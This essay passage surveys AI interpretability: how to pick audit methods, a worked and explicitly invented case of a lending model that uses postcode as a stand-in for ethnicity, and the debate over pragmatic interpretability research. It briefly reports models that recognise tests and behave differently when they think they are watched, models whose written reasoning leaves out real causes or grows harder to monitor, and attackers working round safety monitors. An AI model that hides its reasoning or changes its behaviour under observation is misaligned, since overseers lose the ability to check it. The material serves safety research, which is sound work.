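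Lenders sometimes cite these risks as a reason to disclose very little. But secrecy also keeps bad rules in use, and a rule that people can satisfy with a one-day loan was weak before anyone published it. The lender could ask for the average balance over six months, which is much harder to fake and probably a better measure of how someone manages money. It can also track whether people who meet a published requirement still default at the expected rate, and replace the requirement if they don't.

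The same conflict affects safety work. If developers publish exactly which internal signals a monitor uses, attackers can look for ways around it. Barez and colleagues recommend that developers use several unrelated safeguards, test them against people who know how they work, and fix a flaw before describing it in detail. They still favour open research, because outsiders find faults that a company misses. Withholding evidence also has a drawback, since readers of Anthropic's public risk report could not see the examples that made METR's reviewers doubt the company's monitoring.

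To contest a decision, a refused applicant needs the data the lender used, the factors that decided their case and the smallest realistic changes that would have led to approval. They don't need the whole formula, which the lender can give to a supervisor or court in confidence, as EU law already provides when a company claims a trade secret. This works only if the supervisor has the skill and time to examine the model, because the applicant can't.

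## Choosing a method and testing whether it did the job

Even with full access to a lending model, a supervisor has to decide which method to start with, and so do the lender's engineer and whoever writes its refusal notices. Answering six questions settles most of that choice. It helps to write down the answers before running anything, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that the result was what everyone wanted.

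1. What decision depends on the result? If the lender would keep the model whatever an audit found, it can skip the audit.
2. Who will use the result? An applicant needs a few sentences, while a supervisor needs a claim with a stated scope.
3. What form must the claim take? It may concern one decision, the rate of some behaviour, the existence of a problem or its absence. Absence needs much the strongest evidence.
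4. What can the investigator get access to: outputs only, activations, weights or training data?
5. What is the simplest method that might work?
6. What result would show that the method had failed?

The answer to the fourth question often rules out most of the options. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, but companies keep these private for many of the powerful models that cause the most concern. A lender that rents such a model over the internet can rerun loan applications and change the prompt, but it can't train a probe or subtract a vector.

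Even an auditor with full access to a model may not need a complex method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons from open models unmodified, choosing them by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. This requires no labelled examples or further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. An auditor with a few hundred labelled examples is therefore probably better off training a classifier, while one with none could start with neurons.

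The table below matches methods to the three jobs for a large language model. "Suited" means that a method is a sensible first choice, not that it always works.

| Method | Explaining one decision | Verifying a property | Editing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning with changed inputs | Suited: finds what would reverse the decision | Partly: measures rates, can't prove absence | Unsuited: leaves the model as it was |
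| Feature attribution | Partly: lists factors, but depends on the reference | Unsuited: scores cover one input at a time | Unsuited: leaves the model as it was |
| The model's written reasoning | Partly: needs checking by reruns | Partly: gives leads, but omits influences | Unsuited: may not match the real cause |
| Formal proof | Unsuited: gives a guarantee, not reasons | Partly: certain, but only for tiny models so far | Unsuited: leaves the model as it was |
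| Probe | Unsuited: the model may not use what it detects | Partly: cheap first filter with many false alarms | Partly: can score answers during training |
| Sparse autoencoder | Partly: suggests causes to test | Partly: finds leads, misses some features | Partly: helps to filter training data |
| Activation oracle or natural language autoencoder | Unsuited: invents details | Partly: gives leads that need confirming | Unsuited: mainly for reading |
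| Prompt | Unsuited: no evidence about causes | Partly: can provoke the behaviour | Suited: cheap, but users may override it |
| Fine-tuning | Unsuited: produces a different model | Partly: can draw out hidden abilities | Suited: lasting, but needs wide retesting |
| Weight edit | Unsuited: can work in the wrong place | Unsuited: success doesn't prove removal | Partly: for facts that can be checked singly |
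| Steering | Partly: tests a suspected cause | Partly: can expose behaviour that tests miss | Partly: strong pushes damage other abilities |

No method is rated "suited" in the verification column because none can yet establish that a large language model never does something. If the supervisor only needs to know how often it does, rerunning many applications is a good choice. The explanation column uses the legal standard, which requires the reasons that actually applied. Someone who only wants ideas about why a model did something could use a natural language autoencoder.

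The reasons in the last column also hold only under certain conditions. Barez and colleagues warn that models follow prompts less reliably in long conversations, and that steering vectors often work worse on tasks slightly different from the examples used to make them. They recommend steering mainly as a supplement to other changes.

### What counts as success

Orgad and colleagues call a finding actionable if it informs a decision that people would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. They grade a proposed action on how precisely it is described and how well it has been tested. A claim that a finding "could inform safety research" scores badly on both. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that the work wasn't actionable enough.

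They want researchers to compare each new method with prompting and fine-tuning. They call comparing interpretability methods only with one another "grading on a curve", and AxBench showed that this can hide how far those methods trail prompting and fine-tuning. A fair comparison also gives each method a similar amount of tuning, since a carefully tuned steering vector will often beat a prompt written in a minute. For an explanation or an audit, the equivalent baseline is what a careful person could learn by reading the transcript and rerunning the model.

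A finding should also generalise. Orgad and colleagues would like it to hold across random seeds, altered inputs, and models of other sizes and designs, without researchers having to rediscover it each time. A lender only needs its repair to keep working for next month's applicants, and has no reason to care whether it would work in another company's model.

Specificity has two parts. The component a researcher identifies should explain the behaviour better than other components do, and changing it should not affect unrelated behaviour. If a neuron controls whether a review sounds positive, changing it should alter the review's tone but not its facts.

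A method's usefulness depends on its audience. For a loan officer, Orgad and colleagues would measure whether explanations lead to better or faster decisions. The officer must also be able to understand the explanation, and it must stay much the same if a trivial detail changes. For a regulator, the test is whether the method makes oversight cheaper or more precise than a blunt measure such as halting the model's use.

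An explanation can meet all of these standards and still be false, so Orgad and colleagues keep faithfulness as a separate requirement. Suppose someone claims to have found the part of a language model that compares two items when the model sorts a list. If they are right, intervening on that part should swap the two items and leave the rest of the list in order.

### A postcode that stands in for ethnicity

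In this invented example, a lender uses a language model to read each application, including a covering letter, and score it from 0 to 100. The lender approves scores of 60 or more. After complaints from one part of the city, staff suspect that the model uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. The lender runs an open model on its own computers, so it has access to everything except the original training data.

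The lender will use the result to decide what to tell refused applicants, whether to stop using the model, and which repair to adopt. It also decides in advance that a repair fails if the lender can't show that moving applicants to comparable areas changes the approval rate by less than one percentage point, or if the model becomes noticeably worse at predicting who repays.

The applicant scored 56. The model's written reasoning listed high debt repayments and a short time in the current job as the causes of the score. The staff change one detail at a time and average the scores from 20 runs.

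| Change to the application | Average score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | Refuse |
| Monthly debt repayments of £300 instead of £450 | 62 | Approve |
| Postcode from a comparable area | 61 | Approve |
| £1,000 more in savings | 58 | Refuse |
| Two more years in the present job | 57 | Refuse |

The comparable area has similar incomes, house prices and default rates, but fewer of its residents belong to ethnic minorities. The model's own account was half right. Debt mattered, but time in the job hardly did, and the reasoning left out a factor that was enough to reverse the decision. The lender therefore writes the notice from the reruns:

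> We refused your loan application. The main reasons were your monthly debt repayments (£450) and your postcode. We would have approved the loan if your repayments had been £300, with everything else the same. We would also have approved it if you had lived in a similar area elsewhere in the city. We are investigating whether our system marks down areas where many people from ethnic minorities live. A member of staff will look at your application again without using your postcode. You do not need to reapply. You can ask to see the data we used, correct any mistakes and tell us if you disagree.

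To check whether the notice is useful, the lender could show it to 50 people and ask what change would have led to approval. If most answer "a longer time in the job", the notice has failed this test, even if it is accurate.

One refusal doesn't show a pattern, so the staff take 2,000 applications and run each with two postcodes, one from each kind of area. In 140 cases the decision changes. The model refuses 120 of these only with the postcode from the area with more minority residents, and 20 only with the other. The gap in approval rates is

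(120 − 20) / 2,000 = 5.0 percentage points

If b and c are the two counts and n is the number of applications, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which comes to 1.1 points. The true gap for applications like these is therefore probably between 3.9 and 6.1 points.

This doesn't show that ethnicity plays a part, because any change of postcode might disturb the model. The staff therefore repeat the test with pairs of areas that have a similar ethnic make-up as well as similar incomes, house prices and default rates. Only 40 decisions change, and they split 21 to 19. The model seems to respond to something associated with an area's ethnic make-up that the financial matching did not capture. This is good evidence that postcode is acting as a stand-in for ethnicity, though the areas could still differ in some way that nobody measured.

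The simplest repair is to delete the postcode from the model's input. The gap on the postcode test then necessarily falls to zero, because the two versions of each application are identical. But applicants also mention streets, schools and bank branches in their letters. When the staff swap these for equivalents in a comparable area, 80 applications lose their approval in the area with more minority residents and 20 lose it in the other. This gap of 3.0 points shows that deleting the postcode, though worth doing, left a good part of the problem.

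They try three further repairs. The first is a prompt instructing the model to ignore where the applicant lives. The second is fine-tuning on pairs of applications that differ only in their local references and have the same correct decision. The third is an edit that subtracts a vector from a middle layer while the model runs. The vector is the average difference between the model's activations on the two versions of each letter. The staff try ten versions of each repair and keep the best one of each. They then test these three on 2,000 held-out applications from towns that did not appear in any of the earlier work, and on 2,000 past loans whose outcome they know.

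| Version, with postcodes already deleted | Gap on the cases used for tuning | Gap on held-out cases | Past loans judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further repair | 3.0 points | 3.1 points | 84.0% |
| Prompt | 1.4 points | 2.5 points | 83.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.4 points | 0.6 points | 83.6% |
| Subtracting a vector | 0.3 points | 2.2 points | 79.5% |

The vector looks best on the cases used for tuning, but on new towns it removes less than a third of the gap. This suggests that it captured particular places more than the general idea of a minority area. It also adds 90 mistakes on the past loans, while fine-tuning adds eight. A lender that measured only the first column would have chosen the wrong repair. Real results might rank the methods differently, but a lender would need to measure the same columns to find out.

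Fine-tuning performed best, but it hasn't yet been shown to meet the one-point limit. The 0.6-point gap comes from 48 changed decisions, split 30 to 18, and has a margin of error of 0.7 points, so the true gap could be above the limit. The held-out cases are also a weaker test now, because the lender has used them to choose between repairs. The lender therefore runs the fine-tuned model on 8,000 fresh applications. In that test, 188 decisions change, split 116 to 72, which gives a gap of 0.55 points with a margin of error of 0.34.

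The model passes because the gap is very likely below one point, but the gap is also very unlikely to be zero. It would mean about 550 fewer approvals per 100,000 applications from the disadvantaged areas. Whether that is tolerable is a matter for the law and the supervisor, and the lender shouldn't describe the model as free of bias. The lender can truthfully say that, on letters like those tested, moving an applicant to a comparable area changes the approval rate by less than one point.

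Before releasing the new version, the staff also need to swap surnames, first languages and other possible stand-ins, in case the model has started to rely on these instead. They should repeat the main tests after any later training. Looking inside the model becomes useful if the lender runs out of ideas for swaps. A sparse autoencoder might reveal a clue in the letters that nobody had considered, which the staff could then test in the same way.

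### What researchers should aim for

In the lending case, nearly all the useful results came from reruns and fine-tuning. A lender can be satisfied with that, but it is awkward for researchers who have spent years learning to read activations. They disagree about whether to judge their own work by the lender's standard.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up near-complete reverse-engineering as its goal and would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. They start from the real aim, which they call a North Star, and choose a proxy task they can measure now. A proxy task is good enough if succeeding at it would persuade the researcher that the real aim was closer. In their main example, the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, the aim was to know how the model would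 behave outside a test, and the proxy task was to make it stop recognising tests.

They pair this with method minimalism, the rule that researchers should start with prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and design something more complicated only after these have failed.

The best argument for the approach is Nanda and colleagues' own experience with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 working on them and measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce activations from a few components. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a smaller error meant for understanding a model, or how small it had to be. The team learned far more from the comparison in which linear probes outperformed the autoencoders, and they think they would have progressed faster if they had relied on such tests from the start.

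A proxy task can also mislead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports a revealed misalignment rate of roughly 8% for Sonnet 4.5, but only the most effective steering vector produced that figure. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the programme, objects that it doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real aim. Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers try to break their own proxies, but the review asks who should do this, when and how. In the lending case, the gap on postcode swaps was a proxy for fairness, and it fell to zero while applicants' letters still revealed their area. The staff noticed only because they ran a different test. Having someone outside the project choose that test would be a sensible answer to the review's question.

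Others think the standard itself is wrong for research. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, the interpretability researcher David Bau (2025) describes being asked for an opinion of the new programme at a workshop in December 2025 and answering with the story of Venetian glassmaking. Orgad and colleagues summarise Bau's argument as saying that researchers should be free to follow their curiosity because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful.

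Orgad and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. A 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues described a transformer's feed-forward layers as stores of keys and values without recommending any action, and the idea led to editing methods such as ROME. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a transformer that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text, influenced the design of Mamba, a rival type of language model. But these successes were picked out afterwards, and nobody has counted the lines of research that produced nothing useful. ROME itself did slightly worse than simple fine-tuning under realistic testing. As a compromise, Orgad and colleagues propose continuing exploratory work but tracking what it eventually makes possible.

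Yogesh makes a sharper objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of opening up a model, then have to compete on the same measure with people who don't. The work that survives is whatever beat the baseline, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Yogesh thinks that trying to serve both understanding and performance tends to fail at both, and gives the example of natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions may be invented and can't be traced to particular parts of the activation. Yogesh therefore wants researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving performance on the measure.

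Yogesh is right about the incentive, but the choice is not that stark. The descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 were unreliable in detail, yet they helped auditors trace its Russian answers to mistranslated training data. The pragmatic programme also allows research driven by curiosity, provided that researchers limit the time they spend exploring and then test their findings on a proxy task.

Some critics object to time limits. One commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of their theories in advance, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest improvements, so anyone who thinks these could be enough should usually prefer them. Much of this disagreement is about AI risk rather than interpretability. Someone who believes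 that only a deep theory of intelligence can make AI safe will see little value in a slightly better monitor.

Anthropic's interpretability team, long the best known for pursuing the ambitious programme, has since moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that the team had mainly tried to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into readable components. Over the previous year it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

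One of Lindsey's reasons complicates the rule of trying simple methods first. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, reading a model's reasoning will become a weaker baseline. A method that performs worse than this baseline today might perform better in a year, but only if somebody keeps working on it. Researchers therefore need to repeat comparisons with simple methods for each generation of models, and a research funder has more reason than a lender to support a method that currently performs worse.

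The ambitious programme hasn't ended either. Barez and colleagues recommend the pragmatic approach to teams that need safeguards soon, and the ambitious one to those whose main aim is to guarantee in the long term that a model has no harmful behaviour. They add that the ambitious approach's results still come mainly from small, controlled settings. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that neural networks may be easier to read than most people have assumed. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI and Goodfire discussed a possible acquisition or partnership. His interest is evidence that such research can still attract money, but it doesn't show that the research will succeed.
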